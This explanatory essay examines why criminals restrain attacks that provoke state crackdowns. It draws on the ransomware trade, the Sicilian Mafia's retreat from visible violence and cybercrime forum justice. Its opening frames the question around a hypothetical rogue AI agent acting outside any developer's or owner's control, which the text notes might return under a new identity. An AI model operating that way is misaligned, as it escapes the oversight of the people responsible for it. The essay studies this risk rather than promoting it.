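# How criminals restrain attacks that bring state retaliation, and whether they would shun a rogue AI agent

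## How the ransomware trade works and why criminals might police one another

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for restoring them. Many groups that use it also steal data and threaten to publish it. The trade around this extortion has its own suppliers, partners, marketplaces and rules. Some of its rules forbid attacks on targets such as hospitals or fuel pipelines. Such a rule is a restraint norm, a rule among criminals against a kind of target or conduct that they think brings trouble on all of them, usually from the state. When police and intelligence agencies respond to one spectacular crime by going after servers, money and people across the trade, they also hurt criminals who had no part in it, which gives those criminals a selfish reason to prevent the next one.

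That reason predates computers, and it could also apply to a rogue AI agent (an AI system that acts over long periods outside the control of any developer, owner or customer). Such an agent could bring a crackdown on the criminals around it, so they might want it gone. Whether they could act against it depends on much the same factors as whether they can restrain each other.

### One attack, from the break-in to the split

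A hypothetical but ordinary attack on a mid-sized manufacturer starts with an initial access broker, who breaks into networks and sells the access to others but has no interest in extortion. He has obtained an employee's password for the company's remote login and advertises it on a cybercrime forum, a members' website where criminals advertise, trade, recruit and settle disputes under pseudonyms. Some forums settle disputes through something close to a small-claims court. The forum's administrators take no part in the attack and may not know which company's access is for sale.

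The buyer is an affiliate, a partner who attacks victims with an operator's ransomware. He explores the network, looks for the backups, copies the files that would embarrass the company most, and then encrypts everything he can reach. Under this arrangement, called ransomware-as-a-service, the operator supplies the ransomware and the payment system, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. The operator usually also runs a leak site, where the group names its victims and publishes stolen data. The manufacturer's name goes up there if it stalls in the negotiation. If it pays, it should receive a decryptor, the program or key that restores the files.

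If the ransom is $5 million and the contract gives the affiliate four-fifths, the affiliate takes $4 million and the operator takes $1 million. The broker gets no share because the affiliate paid him a fixed price at the start.

This division of labour matters for restraint because the affiliate often chooses the victim, but the ransom note bears the operator's brand. If the victim dispatches ambulances, news reports will name the operator. The operator has some power over the affiliate, since he can end the partnership or keep the affiliate's share of the money. A forum can also close the affiliate's account. Exclusion, meaning a ban from a forum, partnership or market and the resulting loss of reputation and income, is about the harshest penalty that criminals who never meet can impose on each other.

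In *The Cybercrime Industry*, Lusthaus treats the existence of the trade as a puzzle, because one would expect criminals who can't take a broken deal to court to work alone or in tiny crews. Online criminals also don't know their partners' names, can't size them up in person and can't threaten them with violence. Yet they have formed an industry, and Lusthaus cites the groups behind the 2021 attacks on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline and the software supplier Kaseya as examples of cooperation on a larger scale. He spent seven years on fieldwork in 20 countries, interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals, and read court documents and forum archives. His analysis of how criminals manage to cooperate focuses on reputation and enforcement. These are closely tied online, since a ban hurts mainly by taking away a name that other criminals had learned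 to trust.

### An attack that pays one criminal and costs the rest

Suppose an attack is worth *g* to the criminal who carries it out. It has probability *p* of triggering a crackdown, in which each of *N* criminals, including the attacker, would lose *L*. The attacker goes ahead if *g* is greater than his own expected loss, *pL*, but the group's total expected loss is *NpL*. Any attack worth between *pL* and *NpL* therefore benefits the attacker but leaves the group worse off overall.

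Some invented numbers illustrate how wide that band can be. Let *g* be the affiliate's $4 million, *p* 0.2, *L* $0.5 million and *N* 200. The attacker's own expected loss is 0.2 × $0.5 million, or $0.1 million, which is far less than his gain, so he has little reason to hesitate. The group's expected loss is 200 times as large, or $20 million. Any attack worth more than $0.1 million and less than $20 million therefore benefits the attacker but leaves the group as a whole worse off. Economists would call the crackdown an externality of the attack, like the pollution from a factory that dumps waste in a river.

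The algebra leaves out who does the policing. The other 199 criminals together expect to lose $19.9 million, and they would gladly pay a good part of that to stop the attack. But each of them expects to lose only $100,000, so a member who spends $150,000 worth of time and favours tracking down the attacker ends up worse off even if he succeeds. Each would rather someone else did it. Policing therefore probably falls to people who have more at stake than the average member, or who can punish with little effort. Forum administrators and operators fit both descriptions, because they could lose their whole business in a crackdown and can ban someone in a few minutes.

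Suppose they take it on, and they identify an offender with probability *q* and exclude him, which costs him *F*. His expected loss is then *pL* + *qF*, so he holds back only if *qF* exceeds *g* − *pL*. With *q* at 0.8 and *F* at $5 million, *qF* is $4.0 million and *g* − *pL* is $3.9 million, which is just enough to deter him. If the chance of identification falls to 77 per cent, *qF* drops to $3.85 million and the attack is worth it again.

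A cheap new identity weakens exclusion far more than that. If the offender can return under a new name for $0.1 million, exclusion costs him only that much, and *qF* falls to $0.08 million. Better detection wouldn't solve the problem, because even a certain ban would cost him only $0.1 million against a net gain of $3.9 million. When a whole group returns under a new name after pressure or disgrace, this is called a rebrand. How much of the group's income and standing survives a rebrand is close to being the central empirical question about exclusion.

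*F* also varies greatly between criminals. A broker with ten years of good reviews under one pseudonym loses a lot when a forum bans him, while a newcomer loses only an account he opened last month. Someone who plans to take one enormous ransom and retire loses nothing, since he wasn't going to use the name again. Lusthaus draws on the economist Douglass North, who held that self-interested people cooperate most easily when they deal with each other repeatedly, know each other's record and are few. Repeated dealing raises *F*, and knowledge of the record raises *q*. A larger *N* makes the provocative attack more harmful to the trade, but it also makes the offender harder to find and makes it easier for each criminal to leave the search to others.

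### When the state punishes the group

The crackdown described so far affects everyone, but states choose whom to punish, and there is an old argument for punishing a group deliberately. If the authorities know that the culprit belongs to a group but not who he is, they can sanction the whole group and leave its members to deal with him. Courts sometimes do this when a surgical team has left a sponge inside a patient. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023), an article on the economics of collective punishment, reports advocates' claims that members prevent some offences by watching each other and, after an offence, give up information that identifies the culprit. The article criticises the scholarship behind these claims as largely informal and dependent on eclectic, mostly historical examples. Most of that scholarship also neglects the costs, including the harm to members who did nothing.

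The sanction can work on criminals only if they can find the offender more easily than the police can and impose a penalty that he cares about. The sanction must also stop, or at least ease, once they have dealt with him.

Game theorists who study ethnic conflict describe a cooperative arrangement they call in-group policing, in which members of one group ignore an offence by a member of the other because they correctly expect his own people to identify and punish him. The alternative is a spiral, in which everyone expects a quarrel between two people to spread rapidly to both groups, and fear of that keeps individuals in line. In-group policing requires the injured side to hold back and trust the offender's group to act, and it's hard to picture a government doing that after an attack on a hospital. Ransomware criminals who police each other out of fear of the state are therefore closer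 to the spiral, because they expect the quarrel to spread and some of them try to prevent the offence that would start it.

A government can still use a conditional crackdown, in which it increases pressure when criminals cross a stated line and eases it when they keep to it. The main theory comes from *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* (Lessing 2014), a working paper on why cartels in Mexico, Brazil and Colombia sometimes fight the state and sometimes hide from it. In its model, the state applies repression of strength *s* to a cartel that fights, but only *s*(1 − *c*) to one that hides. The number *c*, from zero to just below one, measures how conditional the state's policy is. At *c* = 0.9, a cartel that hides faces a tenth of the repression it would face if it fought. As *c* falls towards zero, the difference in repression disappears, and so does the reason to hide.

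Lessing proves that a high enough *c*, the discount for good behaviour, always makes the cartel hide, however strong or weak the state is overall. Severe enough repression would also work without any discount, but it may take more force than a state has or a democracy should use. When the discount and the repression are both too weak, a harsher crackdown can produce more violence, because it lets corrupt police demand larger bribes, and cartels shoot at the police partly to bring the price down. The discount carries over to ransomware much better than this bribery mechanism, which has no obvious counterpart there. A ransomware attacker is often in another country and isn't haggling with the officers who investigate him.

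Lessing's cases give the idea some support. In 2001 the police in a handful of Rio de Janeiro's favelas (poor, largely self-built neighbourhoods) left drug traffickers alone as long as they did not carry weapons openly, sell near schools or employ children. Homicides fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a hard-liner replaced the commander who had designed the scheme, police violence rose, and the traffickers went back to fighting. The city tried a larger version, called Pacification, in 2008, and by 2012 violence between cartels and the state had fallen by 68 per cent. In Mexico, by contrast, President Felipe Calderón promised from 2006 to pursue all cartels without distinction, and cartel-state violence rose about ninefold. Lessing calls the fit between model and cases "hardly dispositive", which seems right, since much else differed between Rio and Mexico.

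He also thinks the principle applies beyond violence against the state. In InSight Crime's *Can Governments Deter Violence Committed by Crime Groups*, an interview about his later book, he said that governments can use the threat of enforcement to deter any conduct they choose, provided they draw a "bright line" and make the consequences of crossing it clear. A ban on selling drugs near schools is a bright line, but a ban on attacking critical infrastructure is less clear, because an affiliate who encrypts a small software firm may not know that a hospital depends on it.

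Politics also makes it hard for states to reward restraint with leniency. According to InSight Crime, Lessing regards the fear of looking soft on crime as often a bigger obstacle than logistics, though logistics mattered in Rio, where demand for Pacification exceeded the resources and violence returned. A government that openly promised to go easy on extortionists who avoid hospitals would struggle to defend the policy in parliament. If states do treat some ransomware groups more leniently, they are more likely to do so tacitly, through which cases understaffed investigators open first, and criminals would have to guess that the leniency exists.

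### Why indiscriminate punishment can backfire

The main objection to relying on collective retaliation (state action that harms many criminals in response to the act of one) is that it can remove the reward for restraint. With the invented numbers, there was no risk of a crackdown if everyone behaved. If there is instead a 10 per cent risk anyway, because the state is already angry, the provocative attack raises it from 10 to 20 per cent, and the group's additional expected loss is $10 million, half of what it was. If the background risk is 16 per cent, the additional loss is $4 million, exactly what the attacker gains, so the trade as a whole breaks even. At 20 per cent, the attack adds nothing to the other criminals' expected loss. They may still dislike the attacker, but they have no financial reason to stop him.

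Castillo and Kronick (2020), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug War*, reach a related conclusion by studying conflict between cartels, whereas Lessing studies conflict between cartels and the state. In Castillo and Kronick's model, cartels interact repeatedly and can keep a low-violence pact only if each values future profits enough to pass up a quick gain. If the state responds to rising violence by seizing more drugs from every cartel, it can give them another reason to break the pact. When drug users keep buying at almost any price, seizures raise prices by more than they cut sales, so cartels' profits rise during the crackdown.

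Arresting or killing leaders has a different drawback. A boss who expects to be in prison next year cares less about the future, so he is more tempted to break the pact today. If the state threatens to go after all the leaders once a pact breaks down, the effect depends on how the cartels punish a breach. The threat helps hold the pact together when they respond by going back to ordinary fighting. But harsher punishments take patience to carry out, and arrests make leaders less patient, so if the cartels rely on those punishments, the threat can either strengthen or weaken the pact.

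Seizures aimed only at the cartel that broke the pact work much more reliably in the model. They would backfire only if demand hardly responded to price. With six cartels, a 1 per cent price rise would have to reduce consumption by less than about a sixth of 1 per cent, and Castillo and Kronick note that even the most pessimistic estimates for cocaine aren't that low.

The price effect mostly doesn't apply to ransomware, which has victims and no willing customers. There is no sign that a manufacturer pays a higher ransom because the police have shut down a rival group. The point about time horizons applies almost unchanged, because *F*, the cost of exclusion, consists of future income. Suppose the $5 million in the example stands for $1 million a year over five years. If the affiliate comes to believe that arrests or seizures will end his career in two years regardless, exclusion costs him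 only $2 million, and *qF* falls to $1.6 million, which is far too little to deter him. A campaign that convinces criminals they have no future may well reduce crime overall, but it also weakens the one penalty they can use on each other.

Neither of the drug-war models quite addresses a further problem. A state that could always find and punish the attacker wouldn't need restraint norms, because the punishment would fall on him. Other criminals have a reason to police him only because the state can't reach him and may come for them. So a government that wants their help has to threaten people who didn't carry out the attack, but if it threatens them whatever they do, they have no reason to help. It could make the threat depend on how they treat the offender. Investigators would go after the attacker first, then extend the pressure to any operator or forum that keeps him on. This would be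 hard for the authorities, who would have to notice an expulsion, believe it, and be able to tell it from a rebrand.

### Four motives for the same behaviour

Suppose a ransomware group hits a hospital, apologises, and hands over a decryptor for free. It would be natural to conclude that the group fears the police, and it may. But it could also be protecting its business reputation. Victims pay only if they expect a working decryptor, and affiliates join only an operator who seems likely to be around next month, so there is money in looking predictable. Perhaps someone in the group has a moral scruple about patients. Or the apology is public relations, a cheap gesture for the benefit of journalists and the general public. (Business reputation and public relations are easy to confuse. The audience for business reputation is the people who pay the group or work with it, and the audience for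 public relations is everybody else.)

A group's motive for restraint determines what would end it. A group that holds back out of fear has no reason to continue if the crackdown comes anyway, or if it moves somewhere the police can't follow. Moral scruples could survive both, but they vary from person to person, and an operator with a hundred affiliates can't count on all of them to share the same ones. A group that holds back to protect its reputation will do so only as long as that reputation is good for business. If the restraint was a public relations gesture, the group may not have held back much to begin with.

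A gang's announcement of rules is poor evidence of its motive, since any of the four motives would lead it to make one. The timing of the rules is better evidence. If gangs adopt them soon after a government makes a credible threat, and drop them when the government turns to other matters, fear is the more likely explanation. The choice of victims also helps distinguish the motives. Gangs that fear retaliation should avoid the targets powerful states react to, which could mean sparing an American pipeline company but not a clinic in a poor country with few investigators. Gangs with scruples about harming patients should spare the clinic too. Gangs worried about business might attack both, while taking great care that decryptors work and that affiliates get their share.

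How much a group gives up, and whether it does so secretly, also help to separate the motives. A group that provides a decryptor but keeps the stolen files and still demands money for them has given up little, which suggests public relations more than conscience. A group that drops an attack when it discovers what the victim does, and tells nobody, can't be doing it for the press, though it might still be afraid. Private messages are the natural place to look for such cases, and they sometimes become public through leaks, indictments and seized forum archives. They aren't always reliable, because criminals also posture for their colleagues. A manager who tells his staff to avoid hospitals "because of the heat" may have picked the reason he thought they would accept. Interviews with former criminals also need caution, because the speakers have an obvious interest in claiming they had scruples.

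How the group treats the offender may be the most informative evidence, because punishment also hurts the punisher. An operator who permanently expels a productive affiliate gives up his share of that affiliate's future ransoms. If he expels the affiliate publicly but takes him back under another name a month later, he appears to have punished him while giving up little of that income.

Even good evidence of why criminals held back doesn't show how many attacks their restraint prevented, because attacks that never happen aren't reported. To estimate the effect, an investigator would need to compare the number of attacks on protected and unprotected targets before and after a rule appeared. They would then have to rule out other explanations for any change, such as hospitals having improved their backups or stopped paying ransoms.

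## The Sicilian Mafia's bombings and its retreat from visible violence, 1992 to 2006

The Sicilian Mafia, which its members call Cosa Nostra ("our thing"), provoked a crackdown in 1992 and 1993 that hurt almost all of them. It then gave up the kind of attack that had caused the crackdown. Its members belonged to one organisation whose bosses could have them killed, so this is about as easy a case for restraint as there is.

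Paoli (2008), in *The Decline of the Italian Mafia*, estimates that the Sicilian Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, had about 3,500 members in the mid-1990s, in roughly a hundred local groups called families. Neighbouring families form a district, and the heads of the districts sit on a commission. Paoli describes the commission's powers as quite limited. Almost its only task was to regulate violence against members and public officials. Cosa Nostra therefore already had a body for deciding which murders were worth the consequences when it began its worst attacks on the state.

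### The bombs and the state's response

In 1986 prosecutors in Palermo put 474 alleged members on trial together in the "maxi-trial". Much of the evidence came from two magistrates, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. Salvatore Riina, the boss of bosses, had promised ordinary members that friendly politicians and judges would undermine the case, according to Prospect's *Has the mafia surrendered?* (2002), an essay that draws on interviews with Palermo magistrates. In January 1992 the Corte di Cassazione, Italy's highest court, upheld the convictions, and more than 300 men faced long sentences.

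Cosa Nostra responded by killing Salvo Lima, a politician who had been its intermediary and had failed it. On 23 May a huge bomb on the road from Palermo's airport killed Falcone, his wife and three bodyguards. On 19 July a car bomb killed Borsellino and five bodyguards.

Prospect's explanation of the motive fits the earlier algebra of private gain and shared loss. Riina had broken his promise and needed to show his power, because a Mafia boss who loses the members' confidence risks being killed. Killing Falcone in Rome, where he went about without an escort, would have been easier, but a bomb in Sicily would impress the people Riina was worried about. He stood to keep his position and his life, while the whole organisation would suffer the state's reaction.

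After police arrested Riina on 15 January 1993, his allies moved the attacks to the mainland. They set off a car bomb in Florence on 27 May, another in Milan on 27 July and two bombs in Rome that night. Small Arms Survey's *Guns in the Family* (2013) puts the mainland campaign's toll at ten dead and more than 70 wounded. By then the bombers wanted to frighten the government into easing its pressure on them.

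The government had sent soldiers to Sicily in 1992 and extended article 41-bis of the prison law, which lets the justice minister suspend ordinary prison rules for certain detainees, including mafiosi, to cut them off from their organisations. A 1991 law offered lighter sentences and protection to members of criminal groups who gave evidence. By late 1996 the protection programme covered more than 1,200 of these witnesses, of whom about 420 (35 per cent) came from Sicilian groups. Paoli thinks so many defected partly because Cosa Nostra's violence had become increasingly indiscriminate. Police caught 12 fugitives from Sicilian groups in 1992, 69 in 1993 and 90 in 1995.

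A man who had only collected protection money in Palermo could now expect harsher prison conditions if police caught him, and he had more reason to fear that a colleague would testify against him.

### What submersion consisted of

As leader of the Sicilian Mafia, Bernardo Provenzano pursued what investigators call submersion, the policy of avoiding visible violence while continuing the business. He was an unlikely peacemaker, because he had been Riina's right hand in the 1980s and early 1990s, and Mail & Guardian's *The Sicilian mafia is alive and kicking* (2004) mentions at least 40 murders attributed to him personally. Small Arms Survey dates the start of submersion to the mid-1990s, and Prospect dates it to 1997, when Provenzano emerged as the new boss of bosses.

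The policy was most visible in its limits on murder, though it covered much more. The Mafia stopped attacking officials and ended its savage reprisals against members who had turned state's evidence. Families had to follow strict procedures before killing another member or even a petty criminal. Antonino Giuffrè, a boss who later gave evidence, recalled Provenzano advising him to work out whether a person "causes more harm dead or alive".

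Mafia extortion collectors had earlier concentrated on big companies. Under Provenzano they asked nearly every business to pay, but demanded smaller sums, low enough to avoid a popular revolt. Davide De Marchi, who collected around Palermo's Vucciria market before he went to the prosecutors, said that payments were normally due every three months and that fruiterers and fishmongers paid the least. The charge for a building site was 3.5 million lire (about £1,250) when the scaffolding went up, negotiable down to 2.5 million, and another 5 million when the work ended.

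Provenzano also changed how the leaders communicated. The Palermo commission reportedly held no full meeting after 1994, and he sent his lieutenants *pizzini*, short handwritten or typed notes carried by chains of trusted couriers. Mail & Guardian reports that by about 2000 a smaller "directory" had replaced the old ruling body, which had 14 members when it last met. Prospect describes Provenzano as much more conciliatory than Riina. He ended the hostilities between his own Corleone faction and the Palermo families, which removed one of the most common reasons for mafiosi to shoot each other.

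Anti-mafia investigators believed that he also sharply cut the number of initiated members, so that hired hands who might talk to the police knew less about the men above them. Recruiters preferred educated candidates and the sons of established Mafia families, because they thought family ties discourage people from testifying.

### What the homicide figures show

Two official data series on killings cover most of the period. Paoli uses figures on murders in Sicily from ISTAT, Italy's national statistics institute, while Small Arms Survey uses the Interior Ministry's count of killings by Cosa Nostra.

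| Year | All murders in Sicily (Paoli) | Organised-crime murders in Sicily (Paoli) | Cosa Nostra killings (Small Arms Survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 428 | 150 | – |
| 1991 | 481 | 253 | – |
| 1992 | 399 | 200 | 152 |
| 1993 | 252 | 85 | 53 |
| 1994 | 249 | 90 | 83 |
| 1995 | 223 | 88 | 95 |
| 1996 | 180 | 66 | 90 |
| 1997 | 131 | 34 | 48 |
| 1998 | 140 | 35 | 51 |
| 1999 | 116 | 28 | 39 |
| 2000 | 86 | 13 | 17 |
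| 2001 | 82 | 20 | 31 |
| 2002 | 70 | 11 | 18 |
| 2003 | 61 | 10 | 13 |
| 2004 | – | – | 17 |
| 2005 | – | – | 18 |
| 2006 | – | – | 14 |

From 1995 the ministry's count of Cosa Nostra killings is higher than ISTAT's count for all organised crime on the island, which can't be right if both use the same definitions. In both counts, killings fell steeply between 1992 and 1993, nearly halved in 1997 and were very low from 2000. The counts differ most between the 1993 and 1997 drops. ISTAT's stayed roughly level until 1995 and then fell, while the ministry's climbed from 53 in 1993 to 95 in 1995 and was still 90 in 1996.

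Submersion doesn't easily explain the whole decline. The 1993 drop came in the year of the mainland bombings, before Provenzano's reforms, and killings by the Camorra (the criminal clans of Naples and its region) also more than halved that year, from 126 to 59. Submersion fits the second drop much better. Cosa Nostra's killings fell from 48 in 1997 to 17 in 2004, while those by the Camorra, which had no governing body to restrain its quarrelling clans, fell only from 135 to 122. Both organisations were subject to the same national laws, although the police may have pursued the Sicilians harder.

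Even the second drop needs some discounting. Murders in Sicily that were not recorded as organised-crime killings also fell, from 228 in 1991 to 51 in 2003, or by 78 per cent. Either Sicily was becoming less violent for reasons unrelated to Provenzano, or the authorities were recording some Mafia murders as ordinary ones. Mafiosi also kill by a method known as *lupara bianca*, which leaves no body to count. They usually strangle the victim and dissolve the corpse in acid. Small Arms Survey notes that they use it mostly in calm periods, when they have time to plan, so the statistics probably miss a larger share of murders in those years. Maurizio De Lucia, a Palermo prosecutor, said in 2004 that mafiosi who felt they had to get rid of someone preferred to make the person "just disappear".

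### Why the bosses could enforce restraint

Provenzano had advantages that no ransomware operator has. Mafiosi knew each other by name, family and neighbourhood, and a group that wanted to kill someone outside its own territory had to ask the local family's permission and borrow its guns. An unauthorised murder was therefore hard to hide from those who would object, and the penalty for defying the bosses was often death. An offender also couldn't return under another name, because Cosa Nostra admits only men who were born in Sicily or descend from Mafia families, and initiation is for life. An online criminal can do so, and a rogue AI agent perhaps could too.

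The bosses also had their own reasons to use this power. At the maxi-trial, the prosecution had argued that members of the commission were responsible for important murders committed by men below them, and the final ruling confirmed the verdicts. A boss who let a subordinate kill a judge therefore risked a life sentence. This partly solves the problem of who does the policing, because the people best able to restrain the others now had the most to lose if they didn't.

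However, the same hierarchy had organised the bombings. Riina's control over the members helped him wage war, and the commission did nothing effective to stop him. Control from the top produces restraint only when the leaders want it, and in the Mafia that required new leaders.

The change took a few years. In an August 1993 note, Italy's anti-mafia investigators, citing the Mafia defector Salvatore Cancemi, reported a deep conflict between one Mafia that favoured massacres and another that was "pacifist and almost resigned". Arrests did much to settle the conflict. Riina was already in prison, and in June 1995 the police caught Leoluca Bagarella, who had tried with Giovanni Brusca to renew the threat of massacres in 1994. Brusca was also caught and became a witness. Matteo Messina Denaro, a younger boss from Trapani who was sentenced in absentia to life in prison for the 1993 bombings, stayed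 free and adapted. By 2004 investigators believed he sat on Provenzano's directorate.

The state arrested several of the leading bombers, and Provenzano restrained the rest, so moderates did not simply persuade or overpower the bombers. Nobody knows how much Provenzano could have done without those arrests.

### Strategy or weakness

Some observers think the quiet was deliberate. Giuseppe Cipriani, a former mayor of Corleone, said in Time's *Meet The Modern Mob* that the bosses had "sat down and decided it at the table". The new rules support his account, since weakness alone wouldn't lead an organisation to lower its extortion rates and increase the number of payers. Cosa Nostra also still had the weapons to continue the war, but it held back, at least for a while. In 1996 police found an arsenal at San Giuseppe Jato, near Palermo, with 10 missiles, 50 assault rifles and 400 kilograms of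 explosives, and most of the arms they found that year were new and in perfect working order.

Paoli argues that Cosa Nostra had become weak. An informant reported that in the late 1990s Provenzano thought the organisation would need at least five to seven years to recover. Investigators found that many families had no cash and had stopped paying salaries to the relatives of imprisoned members, one of the organisation's most basic obligations. The Bagheria family, which had once shipped heroin to the United States, was now supplying street dealers in Palermo. A boss from the Messina Denaro family wrote to Provenzano that if the police went on like this they would arrest "even our chairs". The boss also admitted that the Mafia no longer had much leverage over politicians.

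Not all of that decline followed from the bombings. By Paoli's own account, Cosa Nostra had already lost its leading role in the heroin trade in the late 1980s, and its strict recruitment rules made it hard to compete abroad. But most of the evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. The crackdown made open violence too damaging to Cosa Nostra, and the leaders adapted sensibly. Several of the reforms protected members from arrest and betrayal as much as they avoided provoking the state, as one would expect from bosses who assumed the police would pursue them anyway.

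### The alleged negotiation with the state

Prosecutors in Palermo proposed another explanation, that state officials had bargained with the bombers. After Falcone's murder, officers of the ROS, a special unit of the Carabinieri (Italy's military police), opened talks with Vito Ciancimino, a former mayor of Palermo with access to the bosses. In November 1993 the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let 334 of the special prison orders lapse. The prosecution argued that the bosses had used the talks to threaten more massacres unless the government made concessions, and that Conso had given in.

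In 2018 a Palermo court convicted Bagarella, an alleged go-between named Antonino Cinà and three ROS officers, Mario Mori, Antonio Subranni and Giuseppe De Donno. It also convicted Marcello Dell'Utri, an associate of Silvio Berlusconi, of passing on a later threat to Berlusconi when he was prime minister in 1994. The appeal court acquitted Dell'Utri and the officers in 2021. It accepted that the officers had opened the talks, but found that they wanted to stop the killing. The court believed they had hoped to exploit the split inside Cosa Nostra by jailing the most dangerous bosses and indirectly helping the less dangerous faction.

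The Corte di Cassazione gave the final ruling in April 2023. Its *Comunicato stampa* (press release) confirms that the heads of Cosa Nostra tried to influence three governments between 1992 and 1994 by threatening further massacres. But the court treated the threats against the first two governments as only an attempted crime. The time limit for prosecuting that had expired, so the court overturned the convictions of Bagarella and Cinà. It cleared the three officers altogether and upheld Dell'Utri's acquittal.

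The full judgment of the Corte di Cassazione (2023) focused on the lack of proof that the bosses' threat had reached the minister, Conso. The appeal judges had inferred from a dinner in October 1993 that Mori told a senior prison official, Francesco Di Maggio, about the threat, and from this they inferred that Di Maggio told Conso. The Corte di Cassazione held that a court can't rest one presumption on another, and that the appeal judges hadn't ruled out innocent explanations. In July 1993 the Constitutional Court had required separate reasons for each prisoner's special regime, and Conso told a parliamentary committee that November that he was complying. There was also evidence that Di Maggio had strongly opposed any relaxation and had quarrelled with Conso about it.

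L'Indipendente's *Trattativa Stato-mafia, i parenti delle vittime contro i giudici* (2023) reports that relatives of the Florence victims called the ruling "immoral". Mincuzzi's *Appunti in tema di contiguità mafiosa* (2025) still treats the legal status of negotiating with the Mafia as an open question. The acquittals don't rule out every concession, because a minister could have relaxed the prison regime in the hope of easing tensions without any officer committing a crime.

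But a bargain doesn't explain more than a decade of quiet very well. Police kept arresting large numbers of Mafia fugitives after 1993. In early 2001, imprisoned bosses were reportedly still offering the state a deal in exchange for shorter sentences and an end to the special prison regime. At the end of 2002, 672 mafiosi were still under that regime. If officials had promised the bosses relief in 1993, they had delivered little of it.

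### What the quiet achieved

The Mafia's retreat from visible violence did reduce attention. Roberto Scarpinato, a magistrate quoted in a Prospect essay, thought Provenzano had understood that what doesn't exist in the media "does not exist in reality". By 2002, according to the same essay, governments had cut the benefits for cooperating witnesses and relaxed the prison regime, and the wave of defections had ended. To that extent the state eased off when the violence eased, as if it had a policy of conditional crackdown, though nobody had announced one.

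The relief didn't extend to the leaders. Police caught Provenzano in April 2006, after 43 years on the run. He had adopted *pizzini* for security, but they gave investigators much evidence against other senior members. Police caught Messina Denaro in 2023, after 30 years in hiding. Low-level extortion had become risky too. De Marchi told prosecutors that his family was rethinking its methods because the police had arrested so many collectors.

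The organisation survived, but close observers disagreed about its condition. Palermo magistrates told Prospect that the drop in killings was a sign that the Mafia's grip was tightening, since a Mafia that everyone obeys has little need to shoot anyone. Paoli thinks this view badly underrates the damage from arrests and confiscations. Her evidence on the families' finances is hard to reconcile with the idea that the organisation was at the height of its power. Another weakness of the magistrates' argument is that either a rise or a fall in murders could count as proof of Mafia strength. Paoli also warns against declaring victory, because Cosa Nostra came back stronger from two earlier crackdowns, one in the 1920s and early 1930s and the other in the 1960s.

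Provenzano's arrest was a rough test of how far the quiet depended on him. Piero Grasso, Italy's top anti-mafia prosecutor, feared that it could make things worse (Oneindia, 2007), and gunmen had just killed a boss named Nicolò Ingarao in Palermo. But no new war followed. Small Arms Survey lists 12 Mafia killings in Sicily in 2007, 12 in 2008, 19 in 2009 and 10 in 2010. The restraint outlasted Provenzano's leadership, either because his successors had learned the same lesson or because they were too weak to do anything else. Rosalba Di Gregorio, a lawyer who defended Provenzano, leans towards the second explanation. In the press article *Sicilians dare to believe*, she dismisses the new bosses as men who put on airs after leaving prison, and says that "this is no longer Cosa Nostra".

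## Forum justice and the rule against victims in former Soviet states

Cybercrime forum administrators have none of the power that Mafia bosses have over their members, but they have built a system of justice that works well enough to keep strangers trading. It is much less certain that this system can also stop someone from attacking the wrong victim. Russian-speaking criminals do have one strong rule against attacking certain victims, those in Russia and most other former Soviet states, but its force seems to come mostly from the Russian police and intelligence services.

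### How forums keep strangers honest

Elite forums commonly ask at least two members to vouch for an applicant before admitting him, according to Lusthaus. If he later breaks the rules, some forums expel his sponsors too, or make them repay anyone he cheated. This small-scale collective punishment avoids one problem governments have with the practice, because the forum knows exactly which members let the offender in.

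A forum member's profile shows when he joined, how often he has posted and how other members rate him. Buyers leave written reviews under his advertisements, much as on eBay.

Newcomers have no track record to lose, so some ransomware operators make new affiliates deposit money with a reputable forum. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a security company's analysis of how the Russian state deals with cybercriminals, gives $5,000 as an example. The deposit raises *F*, the loss from exclusion in the earlier algebra, but not by much. Some operators set a minimum ransom demand of $50,000, and an affiliate who keeps four-fifths of that gets $40,000, eight times that deposit. Experienced criminals also dislike the practice. In August 2025 a member of the Chaos ransomware group complained on the forum Ramp that reputation now depended on deposits alone, and that unskilled newcomers and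 undercover agents had made it unsafe to discuss business openly.

For individual deals, forums offer escrow, in which a trusted third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. The fee is usually 3 to 5 per cent, so a buyer who spends $30,000 on stolen card data might pay $1,500. Escrow agents tend to be administrators or veterans whose reputation is worth more than any one payment they could steal. A Ukrainian security specialist told Lusthaus that it would be like a "nuclear explosion" if an agent ran off with the money.

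If a deal goes wrong, the injured party can ask for arbitration. Both sides post their evidence in a thread, usually logs of their private chats, and other members comment. On Russian-language forums, the arbitrator is often an independent specialist who hears cases from several forums. In a dispute over malware, he may ask for access to the malware's control panel to test it himself. English-language forums usually have their administrators judge disputes. The normal penalty is a ban, which Lusthaus describes as a form of "social death". Some criminals also take revenge directly, by flooding an opponent's computers with traffic or publishing his real name, which can lead the police to him.

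These courts don't treat everyone equally. In July 2025 an affiliate of the ransomware group Qilin complained on Ramp that the group had failed to pay him. He said his team had attacked 14 victims in six weeks and that he had lost $48,000. Qilin's representative replied that the man was working with a rival who had published victims' names on his own site before negotiations finished and had tried to steal Qilin's source code. Nine days later the administrators closed the case without penalizing Qilin. They may have believed its story, but they also had little reason to anger one of the forum's most prominent members over $48,000.

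### What became of 160 complaints on Darkode

The best statistics on forum justice come from Darkode, an invitation-only English-language forum that police shut down in 2015. In 2013 a French hacker called Xylitol published 4,788 screenshots of its discussions, dating from early 2009 to March 2013. Dupont and Lusthaus (2021), in *Countering Distrust in Illicit Online Networks*, found 160 separate disputes in the 263 screenshots from a section named "scammers", where members lodged complaints. Two assistants read every thread and recorded the accusation, the parties, the opinions of other members and the outcome, then reviewed each other's coding.

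Vetting had not kept out cheats. The leaked database held 348 profiles, and Dupont and Lusthaus estimate from it that about 28 per cent of members made a complaint and about 22 per cent faced one. In the most common type of case (35 of the 160), a seller took the money and delivered nothing. Another 23 cases concerned defective goods. Only 12 involved a buyer who failed to pay, probably because many sellers insisted on payment in advance.

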